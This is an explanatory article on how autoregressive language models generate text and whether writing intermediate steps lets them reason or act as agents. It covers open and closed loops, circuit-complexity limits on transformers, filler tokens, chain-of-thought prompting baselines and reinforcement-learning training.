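# Whether language models that condition on their own outputs can reason or act as agents

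## How a language model generates text, and the difference between open and closed loops

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents all run on such networks. Some critics hold that a model only produces statistically plausible continuations, an objection that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) sets out and then answers. Others hold that a model is thinking when it writes out steps and builds on them, and acting when it also runs searches or edits files. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) grant that "stochastic parrot" suited early models, a label that Emily Bender and colleagues proposed in 2021. They argue that it no longer suits models that use their own text to support further reasoning.

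The two sides mostly agree about the basic mechanism.

### Tokens, context and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, a token is usually a whole word, often with the space before it attached. Text in other languages splits into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

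The context is the text that the model takes as input when it predicts the next token. In a chat product, the context starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Next come the conversation so far and whatever the model has already written of its current reply. Contexts can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

An autoregressive language model generates text from left to right, each token conditioned on all the tokens before it. In symbols, the probability of a text of *n* tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

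$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This equation is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts, including the distribution of texts that careful human thinkers write. So predicting one token at a time does not by itself limit how good a model's text can be. The limits come from how well a particular network can compute each factor.

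To compute one, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token *i*, and τ is the temperature, which the person running the model can set. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with only four possible next words after "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At a temperature of 1, these become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities.

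After the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the program running it picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context always yields the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. The more common method is sampling, in which the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

### One short generation

Suppose the context is the same five words, "So long and thanks for", and the first draw gives "all". The program appends "all" and runs the network again on the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the leading candidates are now "the" at 0.77, "your" at 0.17 and "our" at 0.04. If the second draw gives "the", the input for the third run is "So long and thanks for all the". A model that learned from enough English text will put most of its probability on "fish", because the full phrase is the title of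 a Douglas Adams novel.

About one time in six, though, the second draw would have given "your". The third run would then have read "So long and thanks for all your", after which "fish" is a poor bet and "help" a good one. The user typed neither "the" nor "your". The third token depends on a word that the model supplied, and that word depended partly on a random number. (By the product rule above, the two-word continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and "all your" about 0.07.)

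This dependence, in which a model generates new text conditioned on text it produced earlier, is called self-conditioning. The loop runs until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response. The network's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout. Only the text and the internal activations that the network computes from it change from one step to the next. Whatever a model picks up from its context is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it and puts it into a later context.

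In the ordinary loop, the program does not remove a token once it has appended it. A later sentence can correct an earlier one, but the earlier one stays in the text. Yann LeCun starts from this fact when he argues that errors must accumulate as the text grows.

The model's words also enter the context in the same form as all other text. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares the model to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. The comparison is a little too strong for current chat systems, which mark where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. But those marks are also tokens in the context, and the model has to learn what they mean.

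### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the network processes billions of tokens of mostly human-written text and predicts each one from those before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If "all" follows "So long and thanks for" in the training text, and the network gave it a probability of 0.44, the penalty is about 0.82. If the next token were instead "that", to which the network gave 0.08, the penalty would be about 2.53. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

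During pretraining, the training program ignores the network's guess after each prediction and continues with the word that the author wrote. If the network favoured "all" and the text has "the", the next prediction starts from "So long and thanks for the". Under this practice, called teacher forcing, a model continues other people's text and never its own output. (Text from earlier models does get into the training data through the web, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, but that text is also fixed.) When the model later answers a user's question, it continues a text that increasingly consists of its own output.

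The second stage, instruction tuning, uses the same method to teach the model to predict good responses to a large collection of instructions. In the third stage, preference alignment, people or another model choose the response they prefer from each pair, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of response more likely.

The fourth stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a whole response of its own, a program checks the result, and the update raises the probability of responses that passed. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives two examples. In the first, the model has to sum all primes below 20, and the response gets a reward of 1 if the extracted answer is 77. In the second, the model has to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the checker runs it to see whether `fib(10)` equals 55.

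Pretraining compares each token the model predicts with the one a human wrote. Training that checks only the final answer doesn't prescribe the intermediate steps, so it can reinforce steps that the model found and nobody demonstrated. The model also trains on contexts that contain its own earlier words. Developers use this kind of training to make most reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer.

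Kempt and Lavie see the new training as the main innovation separating reasoning models from their predecessors. Jurafsky and Martin stress the continuity, saying that answering a question, following an instruction and training are all "just predicting tokens". The two views are broadly compatible, because reinforcement learning changes which continuations are probable, sometimes drastically, but doesn't change the loop that produces them.

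### Open and closed loops

Control engineers call a controller closed-loop if it measures the thing it controls and uses the measurement to choose what to do next, and open-loop if it doesn't. A timer that runs a heater from six to eight every morning is an open-loop controller. The heater runs for the same two hours in mild weather and in a frost, and it keeps running if someone opens a window. A thermostat is a closed-loop controller because it measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the furnace on or off accordingly.

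Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* compares open-loop and closed-loop control using the example of a car's cruise control set to 65 mph. The open-loop version holds the throttle at the angle that gives 65 mph on a level road, so a one per cent uphill grade slows the car to 60. The closed-loop version uses the speedometer reading to open the throttle in proportion to the shortfall, and the same hill slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile per hour. However, this simple controller settles slightly under 65 even on a level road, and feedback that is too strong can make a system unstable, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound system squeals.

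FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to another control textbook, defines the terms more generally. Connected systems form a closed loop if they influence each other in a cycle, and an open loop if something breaks the cycle. Under this definition, whether a language model runs in a closed loop depends on what the cycle includes. The model and its own text form a cycle, since the text shapes the next token and the next token changes the text, but in plain generation no cycle includes the outside world.

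Suppose a user asks a model without any tools to write the Fibonacci function and test it. The model writes the function and then writes that `fib(10)` returns 55, but no computer has run the code. The sentence is a prediction of what a run would show, generated the same way as the rest of the text, so it might well be the same if the function had a bug. The closest mechanical analogue would be a timer-run heater that sets its next firing time from a log of its past firings. The heater would have feedback of a kind, but no measurement of the room's temperature.

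**Plain generation feeds back on its own text but is open-loop with respect to the world.**

The notation of Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, makes the missing piece easy to see. At each step *t* a model draws an action from the history so far, the environment returns a record that depends on the action, and the history grows by both:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}), \qquad x_t \sim K(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad h_t = (h_{t-1}, a_t, x_t)$$

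Here π is the model's rule for choosing actions and *K* is the environment's rule for responding to them. Plain generation leaves out the environment's response, $x_t$. The history still grows, to $(h_{t-1}, a_t)$, but everything new in it came from the model and a random number generator. The added text can draw out information already contained in the prompt and the training, but it cannot add new information about the world.

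Agents put $x_t$ back. ReAct, an early and widely copied design, has the model alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation. In one trace that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the model is asked which device besides the Apple Remote can control the program that the remote was made for. The model searches for the program's name, "Front Row", but the search tool finds no page with that title and returns a list of similar ones. The model then searches for one of those, "Front Row (software)", and finds the answer, the keyboard function keys. The second search depends on the failure of the first. The model only generates tokens, and the runtime, the ordinary software around it, recognises some of them as a search command, runs the search and pastes the result into the context.

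A system can use tools and still be open-loop. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, classes a system as open-loop if it fixes its whole sequence of actions from the first observation. It gives the example of HuggingGPT, which plans a full series of tool calls from the user's request and does not revise the plan as results come in. A chatbot without tools can be part of a closed loop if a person tries its advice and reports what happened, though that loop is slow and the person does the measuring. Kulveit and colleagues (2023) described an even slower loop, in which a model's words influence people and web pages, and some of the consequences reach the training data of its successor, which took about a year at the time. They concluded that language models lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. ReAct-style agents now get the result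 of each action before choosing the next.

The survey also calls training on fixed data open-loop, because the loss compares each output with a set answer and the output has no consequences. How a model was trained doesn't determine whether it later runs in an open or closed loop. A model that has only been pretrained can work in a closed loop with tools, and a model trained by reinforcement learning in live environments runs in an open loop when it answers a question with no way to look things up. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between how a model learned and how the software around it is arranged.

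### Reasoning, deliberating and acting as an agent

Discussions of whether models "think" tend to conflate three claims. Pointing out that a model only predicts tokens does not refute any of them, because none is about the mechanism itself. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes an apt comparison to a thermostat, whose response to temperature is real and measurable even though the device is "just" a strip of two metals obeying physical law.

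Under the working definition, a model reasons if the steps it writes lead it to correct answers it could not otherwise reach. The steps need not resemble human thought.

In the sense used here, a model deliberates if more than one outcome is possible when it starts writing, its steps decide between those outcomes, and a later step can overturn what an earlier one favoured. Long multiplication on paper may be reasoning without being deliberation, since there is nothing to decide. Philosophers often require more than these conditions for deliberation.

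A model acts as an agent if it pursues a goal by responding to the effects of its outputs. Unlike the other two senses, this one requires a closed loop through the world. It is narrower than Jurafsky and Martin's definition of an agent as a language model that can act autonomously in the world by calling other programs, since a system could do that without using the results. It is close to the definition in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), in which agents perform actions, observe the effects and adapt. Even a thermostat is arguably an agent in this sense, which is one reason philosophical accounts of agency add further conditions.

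## What writing intermediate steps adds to the computation

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The network turns each token in the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through the layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information to each list from the lists of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. One pass through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the probabilities for the next token.

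A language model has the same number of layers however long or hard the question is. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer prompt therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper. The network works on more positions in parallel, but a piece of information can still go through only as many processing steps as there are layers.

Writing tokens lets a model do more operations in sequence than its layers allow in a single pass. In an ordinary transformer, a result computed in the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token in the context, which the next pass can use from the first layer. The network also keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens, but later positions can use each layer's activations only from the next layer up. A model that writes *T* tokens before it answers can therefore do roughly *T* times as many operations in sequence,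 with the text serving as memory between passes.

### Five cups and a ball

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under cup A. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 4 and 5. Which position is the ball in now?

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | C B D A E | 4 |
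| 2 and 5 | C E D A B | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | C E D B A | 5 |

Each swap has to apply to the result of the swaps before it. Without the first swap, the ball would never move, because none of the other three involves position 1.

A model that has to answer at once must produce "5" as the first token after the list of swaps. If it follows the ball one swap at a time, it needs at least one layer per swap. A faster method is possible because any run of swaps amounts to a single rearrangement of the five positions, and only 120 rearrangements exist. The network could combine the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then combine the results, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 swaps. But each doubling of the list adds a round, while the number of layers stays fixed.

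If the model can write, it records the new arrangement after each swap, as in the table. Each step then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap, so the thousandth step is hardly any harder than the first. But the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of swaps.

Mathematicians call a rearrangement a permutation, and they call the task of combining a list of permutations the word problem for the group of permutations. The cups task is essentially this problem for five objects. Any permutation of five objects can be made with at most four swaps, so a list of permutations can be rewritten as a list of swaps at most four times as long. Finding where the ball ends up from each of the five starting positions then gives the whole combined permutation. The number of cups matters because, with four or fewer, there is a method whose number of rounds does not grow with the length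 of the list.

### What a single pass cannot do

Complexity theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and the gates on that path have to operate one after another.

TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count, add and multiply. NC1 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs but whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Combining swaps in pairs is an NC1 method.

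Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists think NC1 is larger, but no one has proved it. David Barrington showed in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, so a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into this one. If constant-depth circuits could solve the cups task for lists of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

The main theorem about single passes is that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and numbers stored with about log *n* bits for an input of length *n*, which is enough to record a position or a count. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the basic proof. A small circuit computes each part of each layer, and joining these circuits gives one for the whole transformer.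 Its depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

So no such transformer can solve the cups task in one pass for lists of every length, unless TC0 equals NC1. If the network's numbers have only a constant number of bits, the limit is tighter and does not depend on an unproven conjecture. Such a transformer stays within AC0, which is like TC0 but without majority gates, and AC0 circuits provably cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

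Recent breakthroughs in complexity theory have not settled the conjecture. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of polynomials. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judges that the result gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The theorems in this section also do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long logic problems take to solve, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. Researchers had derived many hardness results from that hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, which is a reason to keep track of which limits are proved and which are conditional.

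### How much each number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it can write before answering. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, approached the same question through circuits. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey gives roughly this picture:

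| Tokens written, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Fixed number of layers, about log *n* bits per number |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 | The same |
| About *n* | All regular languages, including the cups task | Idealised attention and a modified normalisation step |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | The same idealisations |
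| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Numbers whose precision grows with the text |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because there are few enough possible texts of that length for a circuit to try them all in parallel. The circuit can then check which one the model would have written and use the corresponding answer. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser bound for this case, and they knew of no concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help.

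A transformer can recognise every regular language if the number of intermediate steps it writes grows linearly with the length of the input. Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. In the cups task, the five states are the five places the ball could be.

Merrill and Sabharwal's general result relates the number of written steps *t*(*n*) to running time on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

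$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big)$$

Here CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) steps, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. If *t*(*n*) can be any polynomial, both ends of the formula become P, so transformers with polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems in P.

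The proof of the left-hand side has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, one machine step per token. A Turing machine overwrites symbols on a tape, but a language model cannot overwrite its context, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there. The construction uses averaging hard attention, in which each attention head takes a plain average over only the best-matching positions. It also hides the current token from attention and applies normalisation to chosen parts of the network's internal values. Standard transformers do none of these three things in quite this way, but the upper bounds hold with or without them.

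Li and colleagues proved that a transformer writing *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, even if each number in the transformer has only a constant number of bits. Each token is the output of one gate. The position encoding, which marks where a token stands, also stores the type of the next gate and which two earlier values feed into it. Attention fetches those values, and the feed-forward network computes the gate's output. Because each output goes back into the context as a token, only the circuit's size matters, not its depth. The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is about a single transformer that handles all lengths.

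The claim that transformers are Turing-complete comes from the result in the last row of the table. Real models have a bounded context and fixed-precision numbers, and the claim can fail under those conditions. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied networks with fixed-precision numbers and no information about token positions. If such a network never stops generating, its output eventually repeats one cycle of tokens forever, and formulas without feedback can describe everything it writes. When used to recognise languages, these networks cannot distinguish two inputs that contain the same tokens in a different order, so they cannot do the cups task. The result doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, which use a different architecture with position information, but it shows that feeding a model's output back into it doesn't guarantee any extra computational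 power.

The right-hand side of the formula above also implies that a problem that takes a Turing machine *n*⁶ time needs at least about *n*³ written tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives minimums, tight up to logarithmic factors, for a range of algorithmic problems. The results cover hard attention, a simplification of the attention real models use. Even a quadratic number of tokens is large in practice. For an input of 1,000 tokens, *n*² is a million, more than most contexts can hold.

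### From possible weights to trained models

The theorems on transformers' extra power show what some setting of the weights can do, but training may never find that setting. The theorems on the limits of single passes apply only to inputs that grow without end while the network stays the same size. Qwen3-235B, an open model that Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, has 94 layers. Even if each round of combining swaps took nine layers, 94 layers would be enough for ten rounds, which could combine about 1,000 swaps. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a 94-layer model solving every cups problem that a person is likely to type.

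Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to compose permutations of five objects. The shallow networks solved the task when they wrote out the partial results, but without these steps they mostly scored about 20 per cent, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5.

Li and colleagues also tested whether written steps help only by giving the network more to learn from. They trained a third group of networks to predict all the partial results as well as the final answer, but didn't feed the partial results back as input. These networks had the same extra supervision and still couldn't solve the permutation task well, which suggests that feeding the results back matters. For adding numbers modulo 7, which constant-depth circuits can do, the extra supervision was enough at moderate lengths, even for shallow networks.

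Trained networks can also need intermediate steps that are unnecessary in theory. Multiplication and deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s are both in TC0, but Amiri and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that transformers need a written scratchpad for both.

He et al. avoid the question of what training finds by starting from an already trained model. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of a given polynomial size can reach on it. Suppose we replace the model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots or a repeat of the question. Producing the replacement and then answering takes a fixed number of passes, which together amount to one constant-depth circuit. So the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. For the 60 even permutations of five objects, the ceiling is almost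 exactly the guessing rate of 1 in 60, again assuming the conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0.

Their experiments fit this well. Four-layer networks trained to write out the running product solved the permutation task at every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written product. Networks trained without steps succeeded only on short inputs, though those with more layers could handle longer ones. By the working definition of reasoning, the networks that wrote out the product were reasoning, even though each step was a simple lookup.

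Nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics problems. On the benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. The size of the drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because reasoning models rarely had their reasoning removed in training. The shuffling results are more informative. I think they suggest that the answer depends on the content of the sentences, and that their order no longer matters by the time the model gives its answer.

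### Filler tokens

If written steps help because they allow more computation, then meaningless filler tokens might help as well. Researchers test this by putting a row of dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews the findings. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that dots did not help the commercial models of the time. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to use dots, but only after special training on tasks that split into parallel parts. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that leading models benefit from filler tokens without such training.

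The theory predicts the restriction to parallel tasks. The dots are the same for every question, so the input to each pass doesn't depend on the output of an earlier one. The network can process all the dots at once, which allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. In the cups task, dots could hold more partial combinations, but they wouldn't add any rounds.

Brauer and colleagues measured the effect of filler in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent. Its accuracy rose from 54 to 72 per cent on questions that add a number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, but only from 21 to 24 per cent on questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because attention runs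 only backwards, so those positions had no access to the question.

The researchers then read the network's internal activations at the positions of the dots and found the intermediate values there. Copying the activations at those positions from one problem into another made the model far more likely to give the first problem's answer. When the model wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as in a single pass without filler, but were spread over more positions.

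Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 frontier models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. Filler improved many of the models' scores, by up to 13 percentage points, but it helped less than ordinary written reasoning. The gains also depended on the kind of filler in ways that are hard to explain by computation alone. For Qwen3-235B, the types of filler that helped most when the prompt contained no worked examples hurt performance when it contained ten, and vice versa. In one multiplication test, the benefit survived even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from the earlier text. The model could not have used those positions to work on the problem, so some of the measured gain must come from something else, perhaps a shift in how the network distributes its attention.

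### Reasoning in hidden activations

A transformer can also feed its internal activations back in without first turning them into a token. One method, which Baherwani and colleagues attribute to Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024), uses the network's last hidden state as the next input. This state is a long list of numbers and can carry much more information than one token. A looped transformer instead sends its activations through the same layers repeatedly.

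Feedback of this kind adds depth if the number of rounds can grow with the input. A looped network could solve the cups task by combining swaps in pairs, with one round of combining per loop. It would need about ten loops for 1,000 swaps, whereas a written solution takes 1,000 steps. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) establishes more generally that chains of thought are inherently sequential, while looped transformers can work in parallel.

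Written chains also have an advantage, because a model that samples its steps can take different random paths through the same problem, while the looped networks in that comparison are deterministic. *To CoT or To Loop?* shows that this helps with approximate counting, where even a weak model can succeed if it writes many chains and takes the most common answer.

Extra sequential computation doesn't require readable text. Baherwani and colleagues describe work by Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024), who trained a model with written steps and then gradually removed them. The model still solved more than half of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions, without writing any steps. Those problems are short, and the model's layers may well provide enough computation for many of them.

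*Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in abstract tokens that have no meaning in any human language. Unlike dots, these tokens are chosen by the model, so they can pass a result from one forward pass to the next. The theorems of He and colleagues apply to such tokens exactly as they do to English, because the proofs don't require that a person can read the chain.

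## What chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning training achieve

Before 2022, the usual way to give a language model a new task was few-shot prompting. The prompt contained a few questions with their answers, then a new question, and the model continued the pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed this format only by adding a short worked solution between each example question and its answer.

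In one example, each prompt contains a solved problem followed by a new one. In the solved problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. In the new problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With the standard prompt, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt and the same weights, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

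The researchers wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests. They also tried commonsense questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water, and symbolic tasks, such as tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people either flip it or leave it alone. The largest gains came on hard problems. On GSM8K, the set of school maths questions, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, with PaLM rising from about 18 to 57 per cent. On single-step problems, the gains were tiny or negative. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters didn't benefit at all, because they wrote fluent but illogical chains.

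Wei and colleagues tested whether worked examples help only by reminding a model of relevant knowledge. They had two models, LaMDA and PaLM, give the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. The models did about as well as with no reasoning, so the steps have to come before the answer to help. Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains of reasoning that ended in a right answer, and 48 were sound. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, just under half contained only a small slip, such as an arithmetic error or one missing step.

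### Which tasks benefit

Chain-of-thought prompting soon became a default for every kind of task. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which tasks benefit enough from it to justify the extra tokens. They screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 per cent with chain of thought and 56.1 per cent without it.

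Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were small or absent on commonsense and reading-comprehension questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, up to 95 per cent of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving them. Writing out steps helped mostly with execution, but giving the model's equations to an ordinary solver program worked even better. This fits the theory of serial computation fairly well, because solving equations produces intermediate values that later steps need, whereas a question about where on a river to catch water in an upright cup involves hardly any.

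The meta-analysis covers only prompting, and few models at the time had undergone the reasoning training described below. It also relies on each of the 110 papers' own definition of a "direct answer".

### What counts as a direct answer

Researchers measure what written steps add by subtracting a model's accuracy without them from its accuracy with them. But models sometimes write steps even when asked not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from doing so.

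The researchers tested 29 open-weight models under three conditions. In one, the prompt told the model to think step by step. In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which is enough to state a number but not to write out a calculation.

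Many models did not follow the instruction to give only the answer. For a question that involved dividing 10 by ⅔, a Qwen model used 84 tokens to explain how to divide by a fraction. On the mathematics questions, an average of 43 per cent of responses that should have contained only the answer ran past 16 tokens. On GSM8K, the share ranged from none to all, depending on the model. A third of the answers were still long under a stricter prompt that ruled out showing any working "under any circumstances".

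Long answers do not always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used a language model to check answers for genuine intermediate steps. It detected at least one in 63 per cent of the long answers on GSM8K and 68 per cent on MATH-500. Most of the other long answers only added text, for example by restating the question. At most 1 per cent of short answers contained a step.

The effect on the measured gain follows from simple algebra. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, *F* its accuracy when forced, *R* its accuracy when merely requested to answer directly, and *w* the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, then

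$$R \approx wC + (1-w)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C - R \approx (1-w)(C-F).$$

A model that writes out its working on every question would show no gain from chain-of-thought prompting, however much it depends on that working, because it also does so without the prompt.

Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode switched off, comes close to this. It gave long answers to 79 per cent of the numeric MATH-500 questions when asked for the answer alone. Chain of thought improved its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, over the requested one. The measured gain was 2.7. **With the same model and questions, chain of thought looks almost useless against one baseline and important against the other.**

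Models differ in how often they work through problems without being asked, so the choice of baseline also affects which models seem to benefit. In about one in five pairs of models, switching baselines reversed which model gained more. The choice also affects support for the common claim that larger models gain more. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, it held in six series under the requested baseline and eight under the forced one, so neither baseline consistently favours the claim.

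On GSM8K, showing five solved questions before the real one lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when both measurements used requested answers, and raised it by 2.9 points when both used forced answers. The examples gave only final answers, and with them in the prompt, models almost stopped writing out intermediate steps.

Neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning. Starting a model's reply for it and cutting it short can affect the answer in other ways, and the correction by *w* failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark where correct answers are often long names. For someone choosing a model for a product, the better baseline is whatever prompt the product will use. But the forced baseline comes closer to testing whether written steps lead a model to answers it couldn't otherwise reach. The distinction will probably matter more from now on, because the current flagship models of three leading developers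 no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, according to Ariel and colleagues.

### How reinforcement learning produces long reasoning

Prompting draws only on steps a model is already likely to write, while reinforcement learning changes which steps are likely. The best-known public account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The company started from a pretrained model and trained it on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. The prompt asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer.

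For each problem, the model writes a group of complete responses, say 16. A program gives each response a reward, mainly for a correct final answer and partly for following the format. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response *i*, and $A_i$, its advantage, measures how far that reward is above or below the average, in standard deviations. Suppose four of the 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the correct responses and pushes down that of every token in the wrong ones. It also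 limits how much the model can change in one step.

This procedure includes no instruction to check work or backtrack, but pretraining text includes examples of people noticing a mistake and starting again, so a few of the model's responses will do the same. When the obvious approach to a problem fails, responses that follow it to the end are wrong, but a response that includes "wait" and then tries another approach is sometimes right. The update then reinforces the whole response, including the "wait". Over thousands of updates, such continuations become common after a doubtful step. Longer responses can also do more computation, and the reward doesn't penalize length.

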